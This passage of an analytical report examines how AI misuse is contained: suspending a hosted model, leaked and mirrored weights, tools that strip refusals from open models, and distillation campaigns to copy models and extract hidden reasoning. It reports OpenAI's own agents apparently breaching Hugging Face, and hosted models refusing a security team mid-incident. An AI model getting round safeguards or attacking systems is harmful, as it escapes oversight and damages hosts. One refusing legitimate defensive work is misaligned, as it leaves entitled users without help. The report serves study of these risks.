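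Anthropic complied but objected that the method was narrow and the flaws minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes later tests in which every other model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the open-weight developer Moonshot, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If those tests are right, the suspension could not contain the ability that worried the government, even though officials acted within three days of launch, because other models already had it. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial reason to play down the finding. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but that does not show whether this particular ability was new.

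There is some independent evidence that use stopped. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 p.m. Eastern time. He then ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. It answered until shortly before 9:59 p.m., when the service began returning an error message with an instruction to switch to Opus 4.8. His access therefore ended four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. He tested only one account, so his test cannot show that every customer lost access at that moment.

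Anthropic also had to rely on other companies to withdraw the models, including Amazon, which carried out the withdrawal on its cloud service. Amazon's cloud service told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a page on an outage-tracking site.

The suspension was only partial towards the end. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, so the underlying model was back in use before Fable 5 returned. Anthropic does not say whether its American staff kept using the models internally. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers on other companies' clouds waited longer. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by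 Reuters, reports that the government had set conditions, including proactive work on security problems.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. Anthropic says that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the method Amazon reported, but that it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Lawful users lost access to the model for more than two weeks because of a security concern about one narrow method, and the model that returned was somewhat less useful for programmers. However, the government could enforce its order by writing to one company.

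### Contracts that hide use from the developer

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule already applied to Fable 5 before the suspension. Anthropic says the rule had real downsides with customers but let it study and counter attempts to bypass the safeguards. Like OpenAI, though, Anthropic exempts some business customers.

In the chikungunya case, the platform sent its customers' traffic through a service with a zero-retention contract, specifically to hide the content. Its developers were less careful with their own work and used Claude outside that arrangement, through resellers and fake accounts. Investigators could therefore see how the platform operated, but the contract still hid much of what its customers asked.

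Logs kept for the usual 30 days may not cover the whole period of misuse. The attacks using stolen keys lasted up to a month and the bird-flu work went on for weeks, so the earliest messages may be gone by the time investigators open a case, unless an earlier alert led someone to save them.

### Successes that companies report and misses they do not

Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these reports. A separate Anthropic study examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen from a larger number because they had enough detail to assess thoroughly. They are useful for studying attackers' methods, but not for estimating what share of attackers the company caught. The September 2026 report likewise presents the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. A rise in bans could result from better detection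 or more misuse.

Anthropic admits some failures, such as the chikungunya operator's return and the Yemeni group's requests that got past its safeguards. But a company can describe only the misuse it found, and independent evidence is scarce. One of the espionage operations in the September report used hotel wifi to spread malicious software, a method Microsoft had described in July. Microsoft's description supports Anthropic's account of the method but doesn't confirm everything Anthropic says about Claude's part in it. With the host's consent, independent testers could measure detection more directly by staging misuse without warning the monitoring staff and counting how much of it the staff found.

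The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that a host can miss what its own systems are doing. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI said that its own agents, AI systems that work through tasks on their own, had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI reached that conclusion on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

### Refusals during an emergency

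The same breach also shows that central control can hinder defenders. After hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's security team analyse the attack, the team switched to its own copy of GLM-5.2, which also kept the attack data inside the company.

Such refusals are partly deliberate. Anthropic says it sets its cybersecurity filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. This policy hinders a security team responding to an attack, because the evidence the team ordinarily handles looks like an attacker's work.

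Hosts can make exceptions for people they trust. Anthropic, for example, offered selected defenders Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. But a host has to vet the team first, and an intrusion can continue in the meantime. Hugging Face did not need permission to use GLM-5.2, and neither would an attacker with the same hardware. A team without prior approval would have to keep a capable model ready on its own machines or work without one for the first hours.

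## Case reports of leaked and published weights: what could be taken back

Anthropic could end public access to Fable 5 within hours because the model ran only on machines belonging to Anthropic and its cloud partners. Developers could take back much less once strangers had copies of their weights. Meta lost control of its LLaMA models in March 2023, a customer's employee leaked a model from the French developer Mistral in January 2024, and Runway withdrew the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024. These models are weak by the standards of 2026, but newer weights are just as easy to copy.

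### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Approved researchers ran the models on their own machines, so Meta had no logs of what they did. Meta controlled only who received the files, and it lost that control a week later, on Friday 3 March, when someone posted a link to a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so no single company can stop the sharing.

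Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who writes online as shawwn, described what happened next in an interview with The Verge. His torrent download was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the unfinished files and found the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. It still worked, and he told everyone about it. Meta disabled the link within two hours. Presser then began copying the whole model to a storage service with free downloads, and finished 90 minutes later. He assumed that thousands of people got LLaMA this way.

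Meta also asked platforms to remove copies. Hugging Face complied with requests sent on 6 March, and its chief executive warned users not to upload the weights. On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's repository, or project page. The contractor stated that most of other users' copies of the repository also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. But Presser's repository held a script for downloading LLaMA, not the weights. The notice made the model harder to find but did not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

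A user can also challenge a copyright notice by sending a counter-notice. According to GitHub's *Guide to submitting a DMCA takedown notice*, GitHub then restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the claimant goes to court. The guide also warns that data are generally not copyrightable, so a developer who relies on copyright to remove weights risks a dispute over whether anyone owns them.

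More than three years after the leak, an unofficial copy of the smallest LLaMA model was still on Hugging Face. The uploader, huggyllama, tells visitors to the *llama-7b* page to use the model only if Meta has approved them. A third-party copy of the page from June 2026 shows 189,033 downloads in the previous month. Automated software tests can download the same file repeatedly, so the number of people may be far smaller, but the model was clearly still in use. Meta had less reason to pursue old copies after July 2023, when it published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download.

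The leak became public because the leaker advertised it. Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker by matching the link in the torrent against its list of approved researchers. That might have exposed one person who broke the terms, but it would not have shown Meta who downloaded the model afterwards or what they did with it. People outside Meta learned how LLaMA performed from what users chose to post. Many early users thought it was poor, but within days Presser, who was also outside Meta, got much better results by changing a few settings in Meta's text-generation code.

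Observers disagreed about the danger. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution objected that LLaMA was still relatively closed to the public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". According to the article, people could easily use the model for spam or disinformation. Presser, responding to similar worries, argued that using a language model for evil takes talent, dedication and time, which bad actors tend to lack. None of them had usage records to test their views.

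### Miqu

On about 28 January 2024, a user named Miqu Dev posted an unfamiliar language model on Hugging Face. Users noticed that it used Mistral's prompt format and wondered whether the company had released it secretly. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model, as reported in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. Mistral had made the model by training Meta's Llama 2 further. It had compressed the version it gave to customers and added a watermark, which may help a developer recognise its model but does not show who is running a copy.

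Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that Miqu Dev "might consider attribution", but he did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files. In the replies, one user pointed out that others had already converted the weights to another format several times, and another was running the model on a rented server for $30 a month. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, Mistral appeared to have no plans to have the model taken down. Mensch had a commercial reason to be relaxed, because he could tell customers that Mistral had made good progress since then.

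In April 2025, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* still offered the files in three versions of between 25 and 49 gigabytes, small enough for a laptop's drive. By then few people were downloading them. A Hugging Face list from that month gives the model 985 likes and 712 downloads, a count that normally covers the past month on that site. Downloads of derivative models had fallen too. A copy of wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF* page saved in August 2026 shows 28 downloads in a month. *miquliz 120b GGUF*, which merges Miqu with a second model and carries a warning that it comes from a leaked asset, had five.

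Miqu lost most of its visible users without any recall, probably because better free models replaced it. In early 2024 it was close to GPT-4 on one test, and by 2026 people could download far stronger models legally. But Hugging Face counts only downloads from its own site, so anyone who saved the files in 2024 can still run them without appearing in those figures.

Both leaks began with someone the developer had deliberately given the weights to. Customers of a hosted service cannot leak a model this way. An intruder who steals weights for private use would have no reason to advertise them on 4chan. No public thefts had been confirmed up to December 2025, but this is only modestly reassuring, because a developer has to notice a theft and admit it before anyone else can confirm it.

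### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model that generates images from text, on a public Hugging Face page. Its developers had trained it on images from LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion captioned images on the web. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,000 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material through that index, and outside experts confirmed about a third of them, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI dataset back online after being cleaned of child sexual abuse* (2024).

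LAION, the nonprofit behind the index, took it offline at once and published a cleaned version eight months later, with more than 2,000 links removed. Neither step could change the models that developers had already trained. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, therefore asked legitimate platforms to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, particularly those that lacked safeguards and were often used to make abusive images (Fortune, 2023). Stanford had identified Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular model for making explicit imagery.

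Runway deleted its page on 29 August 2024, according to The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024). A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still public. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway calling the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. The company's explanation did not mention child safety. People could download the model throughout the eight months between Thiel's request and the removal.

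Other users soon made copies of the model available. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers an archive copy of the file Runway took down. Its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, matches the original's, which means that for practical purposes the file is unchanged. Comfy-Org describes the model as several generations out of date and keeps it for purposes such as testing old software. flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, a mirror of Runway's page, was still online in August 2026. ckpt's repository *sd15* recorded 9,410 downloads in one month in early 2025. Outside Hugging Face, the commercial hosting service DeepInfra had a page for the model, *stable diffusion v1 5*, online in September 2025, a year after the withdrawal.

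Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed in circulation after newer versions came out. Child-protection researchers considered its light filtering a defect, but the same filtering attracted people making explicit images, who therefore had little reason to switch to a safer version.

The table lists removal by the developer, removal by platforms and actual use separately. Its last column gives downloads because nobody has a count of the copies in use.

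| Model | Developer's own source | Large platforms | Signs of continuing use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Meta disabled the leaked link within two hours of Presser publicising it | Hugging Face and GitHub removed material in March 2023, but an unofficial copy was on Hugging Face in June 2026 | 189,033 downloads of that copy in a month |
| Miqu | Mistral had no public page to remove | Mistral did not ask for removal, and Hugging Face still had the files in April 2025 | 712 downloads on a list from April 2025 |
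| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Runway deleted its page in August 2024 | Exact copies and mirrors remained on Hugging Face | 9,410 downloads from one repository in a month |

Meta tried hardest to remove its model, yet LLaMA has the highest download figure. Mistral made no effort to remove Miqu, which has the lowest. Three cases are too few to show that removal requests are useless, and the LLaMA file is for the smallest model in its family, which runs on much cheaper hardware than Miqu does. Still, the figures fit the view that people stop using old weights when they no longer need them, and that developers have little control over when that happens.

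### Copies altered to remove refusals

Many people who download a published model compress it, merge it with others or train it for a particular job, and some remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety, investigated a free tool that automates this removal. The tool's author told them that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that these models had been downloaded 13 million times. The figures come from the Financial Times report, which The Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

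That averages about 3,700 downloads per model, though a few popular ones probably account for most of the total. The tool's author reported the count himself, and he has an interest in showing that people want the tool. As with LLaMA, one person may download a model many times, and many downloaders may never use it.

The American broadcaster NPR published a separate count in the same month. Its report, reprinted by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, found over 6,000 models on Hugging Face altered by one common method, compared with about 600 in 2024. The tool automates the same method, so adding the two counts would probably count some models twice. NPR's figure also leaves out models altered in other ways and copies kept outside Hugging Face. The tenfold rise is good evidence that such models have become easier to make and find, but much weaker evidence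 of how many people use them, since one person with an automated tool can publish dozens.

Removing safeguards now also takes less skill. A Financial Times journalist used the tool to remove them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The tool's author said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google can improve the next version of Gemma, but it can't fix the copies people have already altered.

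The companies' replies showed that they expected to take back little. Google called the technique a known challenge for all open models and pointed to its safety tests before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it releases models it judges catastrophically risky only if it can reduce the danger enough. GitHub, which hosts the tool, bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because security researchers learn from it. Hugging Face can restrict models trained specifically for harm. The tool's author was already working on ways to keep it available in case platforms began deleting altered models.

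Some people have good reasons to want these models. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that they help people catch criminals and do cybersecurity research, and another researcher suggested that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Download counts include these users along with curious and malicious ones.

### Finding harm without logs

Without logs, outsiders learn of harm from what people publish, share or admit. The best-documented harm from released models is sexual imagery of children. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. They cite Hawkins and colleagues (2025) and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online. A charity can count and report only the images in circulation, so it misses those that their makers keep private,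 and an image alone may not reveal which model produced it.

The Stanford researchers started by searching the training data for known abuse material, which they could do without Runway's help because LAION had made its index public. They could not have done this if the developers had kept their training data private, however widely the weights had spread. The search showed only what had gone into the model. Stanford had to rely on other evidence to learn what people were making with it, some of it from places where users gather. Thiel singled out Civitai, a platform popular with people who make AI-generated pornography, because he thought its safeguards against images of children were inadequate.

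The evidence is thinner for text models. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on Trump Tower in New York. The investigators did not have the person's questions or the AI's answers, and the person may have been boasting. On a cybercrime forum, Alice saw one user ask how to get past a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommend the removal tool. NPR's account does not show that the calls took place. Several people on X also said they had made pornography with altered models.

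Criminals can also train a released model for their own work. Casper and colleagues cite Simonovich (2025), who identified open-weight variants built for malicious tasks. Finding such a variant shows that somebody wanted it, but working out how many people it has harmed requires evidence from victims or from the criminals' own machines.

Journalists and researchers can at least test altered models themselves. The versions that the Financial Times and Alice tried answered questions about chemical and biological weapons, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. The tests confirm that these versions no longer refused such requests. They do not establish that the weapons answers were correct, that they would have helped an attacker more than a web search, or that anyone outside the tests had asked such questions. Alice sells safety testing, so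 it benefits when companies take the threat seriously.

Police and prosecutors can most easily act against people who run a public service. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued to shut down a group of websites that let people create fake nude images of women and girls. ABC News did not report which models the sites used, but a website has an operator whom a court can order to stop. Someone using a private copy of a model at home has no public site to trace. If police seize that person's computer, they may find the weights and some of the output, but they usually need a lead first, such as a shared image, a victim's complaint or a message to an accomplice.

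Public evidence about released models is therefore skewed towards people who talk, share or get caught. Hosts' reports are selective in a different way, so comparing the number of known cases involving released and hosted models would show little about which kind does more harm. NPR notes that people have also used popular hosted chatbots to plan mass violence and to make fake child abuse images, despite the safeguards. The two kinds of model differ in what investigators can recover afterwards. If the armed group in Yemen had used a private copy of an open-weight model instead of Claude, investigators would have had to start with the wreckage of its rocket.

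## What distillation copies: experiments and detected campaigns

LLaMA, Miqu and Stable Diffusion 1.5 spread as files. In distillation, the original model (the teacher) stays on its developer's machines, and a rival trains its own model (the student) on the teacher's answers. How much this matters for monitoring depends on how much of the teacher's ability the student acquires, and whether it also acquires any of the teacher's safeguards.

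### Training a model on another model's answers

A developer that wants to distil a model first collects prompts, such as programming problems for a student that will write software. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, points out that the developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often. The developer sends the prompts to the teacher and records the answers, along with any working the teacher shows. Where answers can be checked, for instance by running code, it can throw out the bad ones.

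Then the developer trains the student to predict the recorded answers. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in an answer, the student gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software adjusts the student's weights so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more probable. The number that training reduces is called the loss. For one recorded answer it is:

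L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student gives that token after seeing the prompt and the earlier tokens. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the teacher wrote "Canberra". The word adds 1.61 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 20%, but only 0.22 once training has raised that to 80%. Developers use the same formula to train models on human writing, and it uses nothing from the teacher except the text.

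The method that gave distillation its name uses much more. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), trained the student to match all of the teacher's output probabilities. Applied to a language model, the loss becomes:

L = −Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) × log qₜ(v)

The second sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and pₜ(v) is the probability the teacher gave to that token at position t. If the teacher gave Canberra 90%, Sydney 9% and Melbourne 1%, the student learns that Sydney is a more likely answer than Melbourne, which it could not learn from the single word "Canberra". Hinton and his colleagues also flattened the probabilities by dividing the teacher's raw scores by a number they called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become about 70%, 22% and 7%, so the unlikely answers contribute more to the training.

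Outsiders can seldom do this with a closed model, because its host usually returns the text and withholds most of the probabilities. But a distiller can recover much of the missing information from text alone. If a distiller asked for Australia's capital many times, the teacher would write Canberra in about nine replies out of ten and Sydney in about one out of eleven, and the average text-only loss would approach the 2015 loss at a temperature of 1. This takes more requests, each of which passes through the host's servers.

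Someone with a copy of an open-weight teacher can calculate all the probabilities on their own hardware, without any host having a record of it. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Outsiders can tell because Nvidia, unusually, publishes the data it used in the later stages of training. Every campaign that companies report detecting involved a hosted teacher, because only hosted teachers have logs to search.

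### Filters stay behind, but refusals are text

A student cannot acquire a host's filters or logs because they are not part of the answer yₜ in the formulas. A classifier that screens prompts is separate software, the record of an account's earlier requests sits in a database, and a ban is an action by the company. When a filter blocks a distiller's request, the distiller gets an error message, which is useless for training. The student's maker has to build any filters and logs from scratch.

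A filter can still affect what the student learns by leaving a gap in its training data. Anthropic reports that Z.AI (which it calls Zhipu, the company's Chinese name) tried to distil the cybersecurity abilities of Fable 5 before releasing GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards spoiled the results, so Z.AI's staff turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, where they judged the safeguards to be weaker. If that account is right, a strict filter on one model protects an ability only until a distiller finds a comparable model with a looser filter.

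Refusals can pass to a student model because they are text, like the rest of the teacher's output. A student trained on enough replies in which Claude declines to help with, say, a poison will learn to decline as well. But the student's maker chooses the training data. A collection of programming and mathematics problems will include few dangerous requests and so few refusals, and the maker can delete those few because they don't teach the skills the maker wants.

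Companies that sell closed models have said, with varying confidence, that safeguards do not carry over to distilled models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, warns that malicious actors can copy abilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distilled models unlikely to keep the safeguards. By September 2026 Anthropic was saying without qualification that its safeguards do not transfer, though it gave no refusal rates for distilled models. The unqualified claim is correct for filters and logs, but the cautious wording is better for refusals, because the maker of a distilled model can copy them, discard them or train in its own.

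One of Anthropic's examples suggests that a developer can also use distillation to give its own model a restriction that the source model lacks. Anthropic says that accounts it linked to DeepSeek asked Claude for inoffensive replacements for politically sensitive questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. It thinks DeepSeek probably wanted the replies to train its own models to steer away from subjects that China censors.

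### Style in 2023, reasoning in 2025

Early experiments gave closed developers some reason to worry less. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's replies. They varied the models' size from 1.5 to 13 billion weights and the amount of ChatGPT text from 0.3 to 150 million tokens. Paid raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

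The raters were largely responding to style. On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the imitators closed little or none of the gap between the student before imitation training and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied text covered heavily. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, but not to make them reliably accurate. Starting with a more capable student helped more than adding imitation data. The imitators also wrote less toxic text than the models they started from, so they had copied some of ChatGPT's good behaviour along with its style.

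DeepSeek got very different results in January 2025. *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026) reports that the company used its R1 model to write about 800,000 worked solutions, including false starts and corrections, and filtered them for correctness and readability. It then trained six open-weight models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. This distillation was authorised because DeepSeek owned R1.

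The 32-billion-weight Qwen student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size to reason without a teacher, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever produced correct answers. That model scored 47.0%. For a student of that size, training on R1's worked solutions was more effective than reinforcement learning alone, although someone first had to pay to develop R1.

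A few weeks later, *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reported a large gain from very little data. The researchers chose 1,000 hard questions, collected written-out reasoning and answers from a version of Google's Gemini, and trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on them in 26 minutes, using 16 Nvidia H100 chips. On the 30-question AIME 2024 competition, the model went from 8 correct answers (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%), and to 17 (56.7%) when the researchers forced it to reason for longer before answering. A difference of two or three answers could be luck, but a difference of nine is harder to attribute to luck.

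A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, so the Qwen student had probably learned most of what it needed in its original training. The examples taught it to reason at length and check its work. The imitation models of 2023 were weaker and learned mostly from short chat replies, which showed little about how to reach an answer. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) cites Lippmann and Yang (2025), who found that copied style drives much of the improvement in distilled reasoning models too. If so, Gudibande and colleagues' contrast between style and ability is less sharp than it seemed, because a stylistic habit such as rechecking a calculation also produces more correct answers.

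These experiments suggest that monitoring will be difficult, because a student model that is already capable can gain a lot from a modest number of answers, and anyone can download a capable open-weight model to start from.

### What exact reasoning adds

After 2025, developers of closed models took more care to hide their models' reasoning. OpenAI's models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but users see only a summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an experiment on whether a rival's model would learn more from the exact steps than from the summary.

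OpenAI trained copies of one pretrained student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One kind of student was trained on what a customer would see, namely final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's use of software tools. The other was trained on the exact reasoning. OpenAI then gave both some reinforcement learning. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表*, gives scores from OpenAI's charts on two cybersecurity tests, including ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in browser components and similar programs.

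| Stage | Tokens allowed when answering | Test | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | About 520,000 | ExploitBench | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| After initial training | About 520,000 | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | ExploitBench | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6% | 38.4% |
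| After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 | ExploitBench | 18.0% | 13.6% |

The compute budget in this experiment is how much output the student may produce while working on a problem, not how much computing was used to train it. After initial training, the student trained on the exact reasoning generally did better than the one trained on summaries. After reinforcement learning, it did better only at the largest budget tested. At smaller budgets the student trained on summaries did better, as OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) also reports. Perhaps exact traces teach a long-winded method that helps only when the student can produce enough output to finish.

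OpenAI concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit how much cyber ability a rival acquires. The results at the largest budget support this. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on the reasoning itself led by about 10 and 8 percentage points, and a serious attacker might well pay for answers that long. But reinforcement learning raised the summary-trained student from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro, more than double the other student's score before that stage. A rival that can run its own reinforcement learning could therefore make up much of what it lost by seeing only summaries.

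The choice of training tasks may matter more for monitoring than the difference between the students. The teacher's tasks were programming and defence, but OpenAI tested the students on finding and exploiting flaws. A host that blocked every request for an attack would have let those tasks through. Anthropic similarly reports, from its own unpublished research, that a model distilled from a leading one can help with dangerous biology or cyber work even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. Both companies have a commercial interest in keeping their models' reasoning private. OpenAI also used only one starting model, and it plans to test other students and training methods.

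Hiding a model's reasoning helps only if users cannot recover it. In OpenAI's automated tests, attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For the answer in progress, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both the model and its protections changed between the tests, so the results do not isolate the effect of either. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI gave no figure for legitimate requests blocked by mistake, whereas Anthropic, announcing similar measures on 12 October, put its own rate below 0.1%. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that some defences that look effective immediately after distillation fail once the student model is trained further.

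### The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI report

Developers commonly use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, and CNAS notes that OpenAI sells tools for it. The disputes concern unauthorised distillation by competitors, which Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, describes as a breach of contract. Nearly all public information about particular cases comes from the companies whose models were distilled.

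In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September Anthropic said it had since disrupted campaigns by seven laboratories based in China, and gave totals for five of them. The table lists its figures.

| Laboratory | Anthropic's report | Period of the count | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
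| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Z.AI | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
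| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence. In February it said it based the attributions on internet addresses, technical details attached to requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. It says the details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it traced DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

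The MiniMax case is the best evidence that a host can spot distillation early. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and later checked the dates against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

Two of the September cases gave Anthropic some view of its competitors' users, the reverse of the usual loss of monitoring. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic could therefore read some of what people asked Moonshot's model Kimi, though it cannot see the requests Kimi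 answers itself. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, wanted help judging whether a man tracked by surveillance cameras was behaving abnormally.

OpenAI made its own accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026. It had seen a low level of suspicious activity from 1 July, then 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. According to an agency report in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, OpenAI linked similar prompts to a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it had fully disrupted by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether everyone involved was working together.

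The 16,000 figure counts attempts to obtain hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI gave no success rate and did not say how many users it linked to Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for naming the company. OpenAI told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

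In November OpenAI repeated the claim about Moonshot and said it had told Congress in February about signs that DeepSeek was trying to distil American models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI also said it was taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over unauthorised distillation, and that the pace had risen sharply over the summer.

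### Moonshot's denial and China's response

Moonshot had already denied using distillation to build its Kimi K3 model. On 21 July 2026 Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's business with corporate customers, said that K3's progress came from original design, not from copying existing models, according to the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude*. He credited three techniques, including a new training method that he said makes a given amount of data as useful as twice that amount.

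His statement came before the accusations that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September, so it does not address their details. The statement and the accusations could both be true, because a company can invent a better design and still train its model partly on answers from a competitor's models. Dean Ball of OpenAI attacked K3's open release but accepted that distillation could not account for its performance, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers complained of a lack of evidence.

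On 9 September, after US agencies had named six Chinese companies in a statement on distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless in fact and in law. According to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of double standards and of trying to monopolise computing power, and pointed out that American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese firms on this pretext. The same day, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation but said she had not read the specific reports, according to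 Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

The ministry is right that distillation is common. Nvidia used it for its Nemotron models, and Interconnects says that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has distilled from OpenAI's models. But Nvidia distilled from models that anyone may download, whereas Anthropic complains of false identities, stolen payment details and broken terms of service. How common distillation is does not answer that complaint. Even if the complaint is true, it does not establish that the resulting models owe their quality to Claude.

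### What the counts reveal about detection

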